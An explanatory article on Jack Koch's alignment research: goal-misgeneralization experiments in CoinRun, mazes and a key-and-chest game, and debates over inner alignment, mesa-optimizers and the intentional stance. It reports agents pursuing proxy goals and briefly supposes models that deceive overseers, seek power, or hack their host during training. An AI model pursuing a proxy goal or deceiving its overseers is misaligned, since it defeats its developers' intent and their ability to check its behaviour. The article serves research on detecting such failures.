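# Jack Koch on goal misgeneralization and inner alignment in deep reinforcement learning

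## Who is Jack Koch, and what problem did he take up?

Jack Koch is an AI safety researcher best known for experiments on how artificial agents can learn the wrong goal. In unfamiliar levels of simple video games, the agents still dodged obstacles about as well as before, but they headed for the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) presented these results in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In 2020 and 2021, Koch also wrote several long blog and forum posts about the field's vocabulary and about when it makes sense to say that a system has a goal.

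Koch's web page lists a Yale degree in applied mathematics (2019) and research there on natural language processing, followed by work on technical AI safety. In November 2020 he set aside a month to learn deep reinforcement learning by writing code, using a free course from OpenAI. He explained in *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2020) that this kind of learning might scale up to general AI, so studying current systems was a tractable way to work on the safety of later ones. He had encountered the theory before but had never worked with the modern algorithms. Seven months later he co-authored a paper on them.

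### Why a correct reward is not enough

In the course Koch used, OpenAI defines reinforcement learning as a way of teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error. An agent is a program that receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. Events in the game earn a numerical reward, such as 10 for touching a coin and 0 for anything else. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. At first, the agent's actions are close to random. When a series of actions happens to end in reward, the training algorithm shifts the weights a little to make those actions more likely in similar situations. After enough rounds, the agent usually plays well.

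In symbols, a reward function R gives a number to every step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Training searches for a policy π with a high expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

The expectation is over the levels the agent trains in. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later reward count slightly less than earlier reward.

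Reward affects the agent only during training. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and they alone determine what the agent does. If another reward function R′ agrees with R on every step that can occur in the training levels, every policy has the same J under both, so training on one is equivalent to training on the other. Even a correct R therefore cannot determine how the agent will act in a level where the two disagree. Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where one tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behavior and many candidates may fit equally well.

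Koch had already made the point with a thought experiment in *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment*, a long blog post that he was still revising at the end of December 2020 and also posted on the AI Alignment Forum. An agent is rewarded for reaching the end of a maze. In every training maze, a red arrow marks the end, but in the test mazes the arrow is placed somewhere else at random. Going to the arrow and going to the end earned the same reward throughout training, so an agent that had learned to follow arrows would have looked flawless. In a test maze, it walks competently to the arrow and earns nothing. The designers' reward function was right and correctly scores this behavior as a failure, but by then the score comes too late to change what the agent learned.

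The test mazes are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training mazes. Reaching the end of the maze is the intended objective, the reward that the agent is trained on and that its designers want it to pursue. The behavioral objective is the goal the agent appears to pursue, judging by its actions, and in this case it is the arrow. The arrow is also a proxy, something that coincides with the reward in training but may not do so later. An agent that can still navigate mazes but heads for the arrow shows goal misgeneralization. One that gets stuck or runs into walls shows a capability generalization failure, the kind that earlier research had mostly studied. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a competent one can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

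None of this shows that the agent will follow the arrow, and Koch posed that part as a question. When the reward fits both the arrow and the exit, which one the agent learns to pursue depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to learn one rule rather than another that fits the training data equally well. Langosco and colleagues expected the agent to learn a proxy that is easier to pick up than the intended objective, either because it relies on simpler features or because it is rewarded more often. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for descendants and produced people who care more about food and love. They say goal misgeneralization requires both a proxy of this kind and a training environment varied enough to teach robust skills. Both conditions are common in real problems, but together they do not guarantee the failure, so the question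 had to be tested by experiment.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already named a closely related problem in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They used "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself runs a search toward an objective represented inside it. Inner alignment, in their narrow sense, is the match between the mesa-optimizer's objective and the training objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Koch's maze agent would be a mesa-optimizer if its network had learned to run, say, a breadth-first search for paths to the arrow. It might equally have learned a set of habits that lead it to the arrow without any search. Some researchers use "inner alignment" for both cases, and Koch later wrote about the dispute.

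### Alignment and delegation

Koch had been worried about the field's terminology for some months by then. His October 2020 post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, grew out of a podcast interview with Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The interview was about *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, a 2020 report in which Critch and David Krueger considered how much each of twenty-nine research directions would help humanity survive.

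Koch was surprised by Critch's claim that solving alignment alone would not keep humanity safe. Alignment usually means getting one AI system to try to do what one person wants. But interactions among many such systems can also cause harm, even if each serves its own user well. Critch compared this to air pollution: nobody wants it, but people drive anyway because the driver gets the benefit of the trip while everyone shares the harm. Koch admitted that he had assumed without question that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. He suspected that many others in the field assumed the same, since he had never seen the difference between the two discussed on the Alignment Forum.

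Critch and Krueger organized their report around delegation instead, in which people hand responsibility for a task to one or more AI systems. They sorted the cases by how many humans and how many AI systems are involved, from single/single (one human, one system) to multi/multi (many of both). Alignment is roughly the single/single case. The term "delegation" still makes sense with larger numbers, since groups of people delegate to other groups all the time, whereas it is hard to say what it would mean for many systems to be "aligned" with many people who disagree.

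Critch also made an argument about timing. A company cannot sell a powerful system that won't do what any customer wants, so commercial pressure will tend to get single/single delegation solved. Companies will then release such systems into the economy, leaving no time to work out how to manage many of them together. Koch was clearly sympathetic to the argument when he reported it, though it rests on a guess about incentives.

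### Redrawing Christiano's tree

In the *Mapping* post, Koch turned from single words to the whole field. He started from a tree of problems that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had presented in a talk. The top goal, "Make AI go well", divides into making AI competent, coping with its impacts, and making it aligned. The alignment branch divides further, eventually into outer and inner alignment for systems that learn. Koch stressed, fairly, that his version was only marginally different, but his changes show where he thought the existing concepts failed.

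He added a node for deconfusion research, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for work that makes a concept clear enough to discuss without talking nonsense. Such work does not directly show how to build a safe system, but Koch thought it deserved a place because the field's central terms were still so vague. One of them was Christiano's own notion of alignment, usually called "intent alignment", which counts a system as aligned if it is *trying* to do what its operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. Koch liked that this separates trying from competence, but he saw no rigorous account of what "trying" means for a machine, and he wanted a definition that would also cover systems that are not agents.

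Koch also moved alignment under delegation, following ARCHES. He was not entirely sure how Christiano viewed this. Critch had argued for multi-party problems again in November, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), and Christiano had replied that many important problems would remain even with aligned AI. Koch thought Christiano still doubted that they needed separate treatment before the single/single case was solved. Koch saw this as a disagreement about research priorities, with little difference over the underlying concepts.

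Rohin Shah, whose overview of the field was the post's other model, then sent Koch a defense of starting with one human and one system. He granted that solving this case does not guarantee a good outcome, but said it is a crisp technical problem that people can work on in advance, without having to predict what governments will do or how public attitudes will shift. A solution would also help with the larger cases, because if many parties want a fair system, it is very useful to know how to build one that aims at the human conception of fairness. Shah thought the remaining problems suited governments, courts and antitrust law better than technical research, where his own comparative advantage lay. He expected Critch to object most to this last point. Critch's argument about timing does conflict with it, since it implies that the multi-party problems will arrive soon after the single/single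 solution, with less commercial pressure to solve them. So the two disagree largely about how fast institutions can react, and neither settles that question. Koch's next project dealt with a single agent and a single reward.

The change that mattered most for that project was at the bottom of the tree. Christiano had described inner alignment as making sure that a policy robustly pursues its objective. Koch, following a clarification Hubinger published in 2020, replied that this describes a broader property, "objective robustness", or in later terms the absence of goal misgeneralization. In Hubinger's scheme, a system is intent aligned if it has both outer alignment and objective robustness, and inner alignment is a route to objective robustness only if the model is a mesa-optimizer. Koch therefore relabeled the branch "objective robustness". The narrower label would have excluded an arrow-following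 agent that does no internal search, even though it fails in exactly the same way. Koch also noted that nobody had yet produced a clear mesa-optimizer in modern machine learning. A failure of objective robustness, however, shows in behavior, so researchers could test for it by training an agent and then moving the arrow.

### The AI Safety Camp project and its papers

Koch got to do roughly that at the 2021 AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers to the field form teams and carry out a research project. The camp ran online for four months with six teams. Koch's team included James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an outside collaborator. Lee Sharkey, who became a co-author, was on another team, which was trying to visualize what happens inside agents that play CoinRun, one of the games Koch's team modified.

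Koch describes himself as co-leader of the project. According to the statement of contributions in Langosco and colleagues' paper, Koch and Langosco proposed the idea independently. Other people had proposed some of the test environments. Hubinger had suggested a version of the maze experiment, and Matthew Barnett had described the keys-and-chests game in 2019. The code is in two public repositories, with the game environments under Pfau's name and the training code under Koch's username, jbkjr.

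Shah and Hubinger, whose comments and definitions had shaped the *Mapping* post, advised the team throughout. Adam Gleave commented on drafts, and Max Chiswick, one of the camp's organizers, helped adapt the training code. The camp and Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, funded the work.

The results first reached the forums on 23 June 2021, when jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, described the experiments. The group also released a preprint, and the program of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has an entry by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The full paper appeared at the same conference a year later. The names differ from one version to the next:

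| Version | Authors, in order |
| --- | --- |
| Forum post, June 2021 | Koch, Langosco |
| Preprint, 2021 | Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le, Sharkey |
| ICML listing, 2021 | Langosco, Sharkey |
| ICML paper, 2022 | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger |
| Preprint-server version of the ICML paper, June 2022 | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Orseau, Krueger |

Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, joined after the 2021 preprint, and Le is no longer listed as an author in 2022. Langosco, Koch and Sharkey share equal credit on the 2022 paper. Its formal definition builds on earlier work led by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind on distinguishing goal-directed systems from other kinds, but Orseau's name is missing from the official conference version. The group's central term in 2021 was "objective robustness failures"; for the 2022 paper they adopted "goal misgeneralization" from a paper by Shah and colleagues.

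## What did the CoinRun, maze and key-collecting experiments find?

The group's 2021 and 2022 papers describe four main experiments with trained agents. All follow the pattern of Koch's red-arrow maze, in which a proxy matches the reward in training but not in the test. Each time, the agent kept its skills and mostly pursued the proxy. But the experiments differ a good deal in how clearly they show a wrong goal and how much the mistake hurt the agent's performance.

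The games come from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style games in which a program generates each level. Its designers wanted to test whether agents learn skills that carry over to new levels, since an agent that sees thousands of different levels can't rely on memorized moves. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, while limiting how much each update can change the policy. The agent sees only the pixels of the current frame and has no memory of earlier ones.

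The agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, but the trained agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

The agents never saw the altered levels before the test, except in one series of CoinRun runs. Langosco and colleagues report in the conference text that the behavior was consistent across ten random seeds (training runs with different random starting points). In the final version, they write only "multiple" seeds.

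### CoinRun: the coin or the end of the level?

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, next to a wall. Touching the coin earns the only reward and ends the level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, described the goal as collecting the coin and always put it at the far right. In the standard game, an agent that learned to go right would therefore earn the same reward as one that learned to get the coin. The researchers changed only the test levels, placing the coin at a random spot the agent could reach.

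In those levels, the agent generally ignored the coin, dodged the obstacles as well as before and ran to the end. For comparison, the conference slides of Langosco and colleagues include a capability generalization failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. The result also differs from an older example whose influence jbkjr and Langosco hoped to match, in which an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored well on a badly chosen reward by circling around collecting points instead of finishing the race. The CoinRun agent scored badly even though its reward was the right one.

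An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident in many levels, because it runs through the whole level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the training, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The evidence for a wrong goal therefore comes from the levels where the coin lay off the agent's route and the agent went past it.

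Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it anyway, which gave them a baseline failure rate. Their trained agent failed slightly less often than this baseline, even though the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The simplest reading is that the coin attracted the agent, but usually too weakly to draw it off its route. "Move right" is then a good description of the agent's behavioral objective, though probably not a complete one.

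The group also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in between 0% and 20% of the training levels. Randomizing it in 2% of them, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000, sharply reduced the rate of goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. In the comments on jbkjr and Langosco's post, the forum user adamShimi read the 2021 chart as showing a drop to about a third of the original rate. He also noticed that capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, had become more frequent. He guessed that a few randomly placed coins might be enough to show the agent that running right doesn't always work, but not enough to teach it the harder skill of fetching them. If so, the small amount of variety led to more capability failures, though agents trained without it clearly missed more coins.

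The 2% result is striking because the other variety in the training levels had helped so little. The agents had trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts and enemies, which was enough to make them good at running and jumping. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so this variety did nothing to separate the coin from its location.

### The mazes: a corner, then a color

In the next game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The standard version puts the cheese in a random spot. The group fixed it in the upper right corner for training, then made its position random again for the test. In the test, the mouse went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

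So far this repeats CoinRun with a proxy that the researchers planted. They then weakened the proxy by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and trained agents with region sizes from 1 to 16. With a larger region, going to the corner no longer guarantees the cheese, so the training reward distinguishes between the two goals. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

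The proxy lasted longer in the maze than in CoinRun, where randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels did much to weaken it. One difference is that the coin could be anywhere in those CoinRun levels, which completely broke the link between the proxy and the goal. In the maze, the cheese was never far from the corner, so heading up and to the right remained a good first move in every training level. That can't be the whole explanation, however, because *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the paper by Shah and colleagues from which the group took its term, reports a CoinRun agent that trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level and could then find coins anywhere. The proxy seems harder to dislodge in the maze than in CoinRun, and these experiments don't explain why.

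CoinRun and the first maze experiment test whether the agent pursues a visible object, a coin or cheese, or a position. The second maze experiment tests whether it goes by color or shape. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n=102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. In the 2021 version, the agent trained to reach a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, so the agents favored color over shape with both sets of objects.

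The 89% may be partly due to what the agent could see. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half of the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent may sometimes have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible. This would not explain the 2021 result in the same way, since neither test object was a line.

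### Keys and chests: a useful step that became the goal

The last game is also a maze, this time with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

In the key-collecting experiment, a training level might have five keys and ten chests. Each key opens one chest, so the agent can open at most five, and finding the keys is the hard part. A test level might have ten keys and five chests, so the agent needs only five of the keys. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.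 jbkjr and Langosco described its behavioral objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

Collecting keys was an imperfect proxy for the reward even in training, because a key on its own never earned anything. Langosco and colleagues present this as a case of an agent learning to pursue an instrumental goal, something useful only as a means to the reward.

But the claim that the agent learned the wrong goal is also weakest in the key-collecting experiment. adamShimi suggested that the agent had instead learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. Such an agent still opens every chest, and loses reward only by opening them later. With the group's discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened 100 steps later counts about 10% less. That looks more like an inefficient way of pursuing the right goal. Average reward was much lower in the key-rich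 levels than in training, which suggests a bigger loss, but the comparison is rough because the maximum reward depends on how many keys and chests a level holds. The episodes in which the agent chased its own inventory are better evidence that keys had become a goal in themselves.

### What the actor and the critic had learned

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might have learned to move right or to head for the tall wall there. Its behavior in the ordinary test levels is consistent with both, and doesn't show whether some part of the network still assigned value to the coin while the actor ran past it.

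In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco tried to answer the second question by looking inside a network. They used the tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article by Jacob Hilton and colleagues that had analyzed an agent trained on standard CoinRun. In that analysis, the coin seemed to raise the critic's estimate, and one of the features the network detected was clearly the coin. jbkjr and Langosco first confirmed that Hilton's published agent failed in the same way as their own, then repeated the analysis on levels with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Instead of one clear coin feature, several features responded to images with coins in them, often together with buzzsaws or colored ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive.

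In a simpler check that gave a clearer answer, Koch and his coauthors tracked the critic's value estimate through one episode. The estimate rose far more as the agent neared the right-hand wall than it did in response to the coin. They concluded that the actor and the critic had both come to favor the proxy over the coin.

Hilton himself replied in the comments. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level, but he found several problems with the analysis of its network:

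- There are two versions of CoinRun. The network had trained on the original, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks some gray squares in the top left of the screen. The test images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the coin's position.
- The group had used the altered levels both to pick out the most important features and to measure how those features affected the estimate. A coin feature might still have had some effect, but too little to be among the ones selected.
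- If the coin did matter less, the cause could lie in the early layers (the network detects the coin less strongly) or in the later ones (the estimate depends less on detecting it). Hilton thought it was probably a mixture.
- The tool illustrates a feature with the images that activate it most. Coins can appear in most of these images even if the feature gives them only a little weight.

This means that the 2021 pictures are weak evidence of what the critic had learned, and so is a graph of one episode (adamShimi asked whether the researchers had tried more than one). But it doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the coin after all.

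The 2022 paper replaced that single episode with larger tests. Across 950 images, the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest at the end wall. To test the actor, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the actor walked through it every time it reached one (n=114). This favors "move right" as the actor's goal, since an actor aiming for the wall would have no reason to continue past it. The result is not conclusive, because training levels ended at the coin beside the wall and the agent had never learned what to do after arriving.

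So the two outputs of one network had learned different proxies, the critic a place and the actor a direction. This may be because the critic has to estimate how near the reward is, and seeing the wall helps with that while knowing to go right does not. The actor only has to pick a move, and in CoinRun the best move is usually to the right. Even if this conjecture is wrong, a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been mistaken.

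Langosco and colleagues were more cautious this time about interpreting visualizations of the network. They mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's estimate, and found large effects from the end wall and occasional ones from the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. They ignored whether an effect was positive or negative because buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes had positive effects. They concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

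### Why these proxies?

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires both varied training and a suitable proxy. Without enough variety in training, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions that don't work in new levels, which is a capability failure. The proxy is necessary because an agent that earned high reward in training must have been pursuing something correlated with that reward.

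The group had more guesses than findings about which proxy an agent learns. In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco thought the agents had learned the simplest rule in terms of actions, which was to keep going right in CoinRun and to keep going to the top right in the cheese maze. adamShimi objected that getting to the corner of a maze is much more complicated than moving right. This seems correct, because the way to the corner often leads left or down first. The 2022 paper instead distinguishes the two, describing the CoinRun actor's proxy as directional and the maze agent's as a location.

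Langosco and colleagues also guess that agents prefer proxies that yield reward more often. They cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward if they train on a proxy reward instead. But none of the four experiments varied how often the proxy yielded reward while holding the rest fixed, so they don't test this idea. They also don't measure simplicity independently, and "right" seems simpler than "coin" partly because we know which one the agent learned.

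### Could the agent have known?

A skeptic may argue that the CoinRun agent did nothing wrong by going right instead of getting the coin. Both earned the same reward in every training level, and nothing in training indicated which one the designers intended.

The premise is true of standard CoinRun, the maze with the cheese in the corner and the color maze. In the color maze it isn't obvious which choice is the mistake, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems. They reply that this ambiguity is the problem they wanted to demonstrate. According to the group's 2021 preprint, the agent cannot identify the reward function from its training, so even with a correct reward, the choice depends on inductive bias.

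CoinRun's designers built the game to measure generalization and stated that the goal was to collect the coin, but they put the coin at the same end of every level. An agent could therefore do very well on the benchmark, and its score wouldn't show whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

The objection also doesn't cover all of the results. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the training reward favored looking for cheese, but the agents still relied on location. The key game also gave rewards only for chests. An agent can evidently keep a proxy after the training data begin to count against it, at least while the proxy is still useful.

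A skeptic can fairly say that much of the problem in these games was easy to fix. Putting the coin somewhere else in a small share of training levels removed most of the ambiguity and most of the failures. The preprint states that the experiments show such failures exist but do not prove that they will occur in problems of real interest. How well this fix works elsewhere depends on whether designers can guess the proxy in advance, since they have to know what to vary. In CoinRun, it was easy to guess that the coin's position mattered, but even in such a small game the group needed a special test to tell "move right" from "move to the wall".

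## What does it mean to say that an agent has the wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. One can say that it had the right skills but the wrong goal, or that it never learned to fetch coins. Both descriptions fit its behavior, so calling it "goal misgeneralization" requires a reason to prefer the first. Koch looked for such a reason with his team in June 2021 and then alone that summer. The formal answer in the 2022 paper came from someone else.

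### Two ways of dividing up alignment

On 23 June 2021, the day its experiments appeared on the forums, the team also published a discussion post about objective robustness and inner alignment terminology. The post uses "we" throughout, so its arguments are the group's, not Koch's alone. It compares two framings of the alignment problem.

The objective-focused framing comes from Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), whose definitions Koch had used in his *Mapping* post. It divides the problem into specifying the right goal and making sure the model adopts it. In this framing, an objective function is outer aligned if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, would be intent aligned. The objective therefore has to give the right answer in every possible situation.

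In Shah's generalization-focused framing, an objective function is outer aligned if it produces the behavior people want on the training distribution. Everything else falls under robustness, which means the trained model should still behave acceptably when the situation changes.

If CoinRun's designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end instead of touching the coin, the same training would have produced the same network, because the coin was always at that end during training. For Hubinger, ignoring a coin placed elsewhere would then be a failure of outer alignment, because an optimal model for that reward would also ignore it. With the actual coin reward, the same behavior is a failure of objective robustness. For Shah, both rewards are outer aligned and both cases are failures to generalize.

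The team thought Shah's version was better suited to building aligned models, because developers can only check behavior on the training distribution, which is also the only place where the objective affects the model. One commenter tested this framing with the case of a model that, during training, hacks the computer it is running on and starts doing catastrophic things over the internet. The framing would class this as a failure of outer alignment because it attributes bad behavior in training to the objective, even though the objective may have been fine.

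### Why every policy does well by its own objective

Hubinger's scheme also separates competence from goals. An agent is capability robust if it keeps performing well on its behavioral objective out of distribution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines the behavioral objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behavior. The team argued that the separation fails under this definition.

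If the inference method assumes that the agent behaves optimally, it looks for a reward that makes the behavior optimal, and such a reward always exists. For a policy π that picks one action in each state, one can write

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and π then earns the maximum at every step. Take a maze agent that gets stuck in a corner and pushes against the wall until time runs out. According to this reward, pushing against the wall was its goal, and it achieved it perfectly. The "objective" is only the policy in another notation. No agent can fail at an objective of this kind, so capability failures disappear.

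Measuring capability against the training reward doesn't restore the distinction between capability failures and objective failures. The stuck agent does badly on that reward, but its behavioral objective also differs from it, so under the strict definition every capability failure is also an objective failure. Another commenter asked the team for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure.

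The team considered two solutions. Inverse reinforcement learning could correct for the agent's biases, which would bring the result closer to what the agent is "trying" to do. The stuck agent might then count as wanting the cheese and being bad at getting it. But someone has to decide what is a bias and what is a strange preference, and they can't tell from the behavior. Alternatively, one could infer the objective from a limited set of observations, such as the training levels. But many objectives will fit those observations, as two did in CoinRun, and they may lead to different predictions about what happens next.

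With unlimited observations, by contrast, there would be no need to ask about a model's objective, because someone who knew what the model would do in every situation would already know whether it was safe.

The team concluded that capability failures and goal failures lie on a spectrum. They kept the distinction because a capable model with the wrong goal is more dangerous than an inept one. They called the wrong-goal description of CoinRun "more natural" because the agent could still avoid obstacles and get through new levels. That seems right, but it is a judgment about which description is more useful, and the definitions they had taken from earlier work did not support it.

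### Why the team avoided "inner alignment"

The team acknowledged in a footnote that its results could correctly be called a demonstration of inner misalignment in the broad sense of the term. It chose "objective robustness" because many readers strongly associated inner alignment with mesa-optimizers and might have thought that the experiments had produced one. The team stated in the post that the experiments had not done so.

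Langosco and colleagues repeat this in 2022 and add that a mesa-optimizer can have the right objective but pursue it by bad means. For example, a prediction system might act to make its own predictions come true. Hypothetically, mesa-optimization could also lead to deception or power-seeking even on the training distribution, where goal misgeneralization by definition does not occur.

The replies did not settle the terminology. The forum user abergal wanted "inner alignment" to cover all objective robustness failures and "mesa-optimization failures" to name the narrower kind. Shah strongly preferred the generalization-focused framing, but pointed out that his support was not independent evidence, because the post's account of that framing drew on his talks and comments.

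### Does the goal have to be inside the network?

In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, found the word "intent" confusing in Hubinger's scheme, which defined intent alignment through the behavioral objective. If that objective comes from what the system does, it is hard to see what "intent" adds to a description of the system's effects.

Demski proposed defining intent alignment in terms of the mesa-objective instead, the goal represented inside the model. Outer and inner alignment would then together make up intent alignment, as beginners tend to expect. A new term, "inner robustness", would mean that the model keeps pursuing its mesa-objective well in new situations. The proposal avoids the problem of the stuck agent, because an agent can have a goal represented inside it and still fail to achieve it. But it only works for models that have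 such a goal, and it leaves out objective robustness, which Demski considered an important subgoal.

In a reply on the page *All of jbkjr's Comments + Replies*, Koch agreed that intent should refer to something internal, but not that it should require a mesa-optimizer, which neither he nor Shah expected to see in practice. He argued that if intentional behavior requires an explicit mesa-objective, then humans can't act intentionally either, because their goals are a messier mixture of competing drives and habits. He wanted a concept for the cases between an explicit internal objective and one that an observer merely attributes to the agent.

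Evan R. Murphy later questioned Koch's statement about Shah, quoting an older comment in which Shah argued that general AI built by deep learning would involve mesa-optimization. Part of the disagreement seems to be over what "mesa-objective" means. Shah told Demski that he doubted mesa-objectives in the usual sense, such as a simple function the system maximizes, but had no objection if the term just meant whatever the system is trying to do.

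Edouard Harris tried to defend the behavioral approach with a result from inverse reinforcement learning. Under certain conditions, an experimenter who can put an agent into every possible environment and watch what it does can recover its reward function almost uniquely, up to changes of scale. These conditions include a finite set of states and an agent that always acts optimally. Harris first identified this function with the mesa-objective. He later said it was instead the behavioral objective, because an agent can act against its internal goal. For example, a person may want above all to be happy and still do things that make them unhappy.

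Koch objected that putting "the same agent" into another environment assumes a clean boundary between agent and environment, and he thought such boundaries exist only in our descriptions of the world. Harris agreed, but replied that anyone who asks what something is optimizing for has already drawn a boundary around it.

On 26 July 2021, Demski published a second post that combined both framings in one diagram, as alternative routes to a safe system. While doing so, he noticed a gap in the generalization-focused route. If robustness means staying true to the training objective in new situations, the model has to get information about that objective from somewhere, but only the objective's values on the training data can affect the model. After an exchange with Shah, he weakened the requirement so that the model's behavior only has to generalize "acceptably".

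Demski suspected that Koch really wanted a behavioral definition of goals and should side with Shah. jbkjr answered that he was "very unsatisfied" with a purely behavioral definition, because a deceptive model would look just like an honest one in training. He expected that powerful systems might well represent their goals internally, but doubted that anyone would find one part of a network that the rest was optimizing for. Demski said he was similarly conflicted and that both routes looked "a bit doomed".

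Alex Turner later criticized the strategy of putting what we want into a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about that. According to the summary in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), he argued that each step either adds a serious but avoidable difficulty or assumes something that need not be true.

### Koch on the intentional stance

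Koch wrote *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, published on 31 August 2021, during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Richard Ngo mentored him. It is mainly a close reading of a chapter by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do:

- The physical stance uses the laws of physics, as when one calculates the path of a rock sliding down a slope.
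- The design stance assumes that a thing will work as its designers meant it to. Most people use computers this way, without thinking about the electronics.
- The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been able to observe, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

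Dennett thought it a mistake to look for a line between real and merely apparent beliefs, though most people will say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer without really wanting anything. A thermostat's beliefs are minimal because little in it is specifically about temperature. Connected to other equipment, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As a system gains more senses and more ways to act, its internal states fit one particular environment more closely, and it becomes harder to repurpose in this way. According to Dennett, real beliefs don't appear at any particular step in the series from thermostats to household robots to people.

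In his other thought experiment, Martians are so intelligent that they can predict human society particle by particle. They wouldn't need to think of people as having beliefs, just as an engineer doesn't need to think of a thermostat that way. Whether something is worth treating as an agent therefore depends partly on the observer. But the Martians would miss something real, because beliefs and desires are patterns in human behavior that predict it unusually well for how simple they are.

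The emphasis on simplicity helps with the agent stuck in the corner, because saying "it wants to push against this wall" adds nothing to a list of its actions. By contrast, "it wants to get to the end of the level" is a short description that predicts what the CoinRun agent will do in thousands of levels. On this view, a reward that merely restates a policy is a poor candidate for a goal, even though the policy maximizes it.

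Koch himself held that being an agent just means being reliably predictable as one. He advised people in AI safety to stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and to ask instead how useful it is to model a given system that way. In his view, if a future language model acts like an agent when given a certain prompt, and nobody can explain its behavior equally well by its design or mechanism, then it really is an agent with that prompt. Its internal workings are secondary to the definition, though Koch thought understanding them was probably the best way to predict its behavior in new situations.

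The second point is that people apply the same stance to themselves. One part of the mind observes signals from other parts and summarizes them as the beliefs and wishes of a single agent. Koch thought that much of the puzzle about "real" agency comes from a sense that our own desires are different in kind from those we attribute to other things. He found that this point cleared up more of his own confusion than the first. It is also more speculative, because it depends on a sketch of how brain regions interact that he based partly on how things felt to him.

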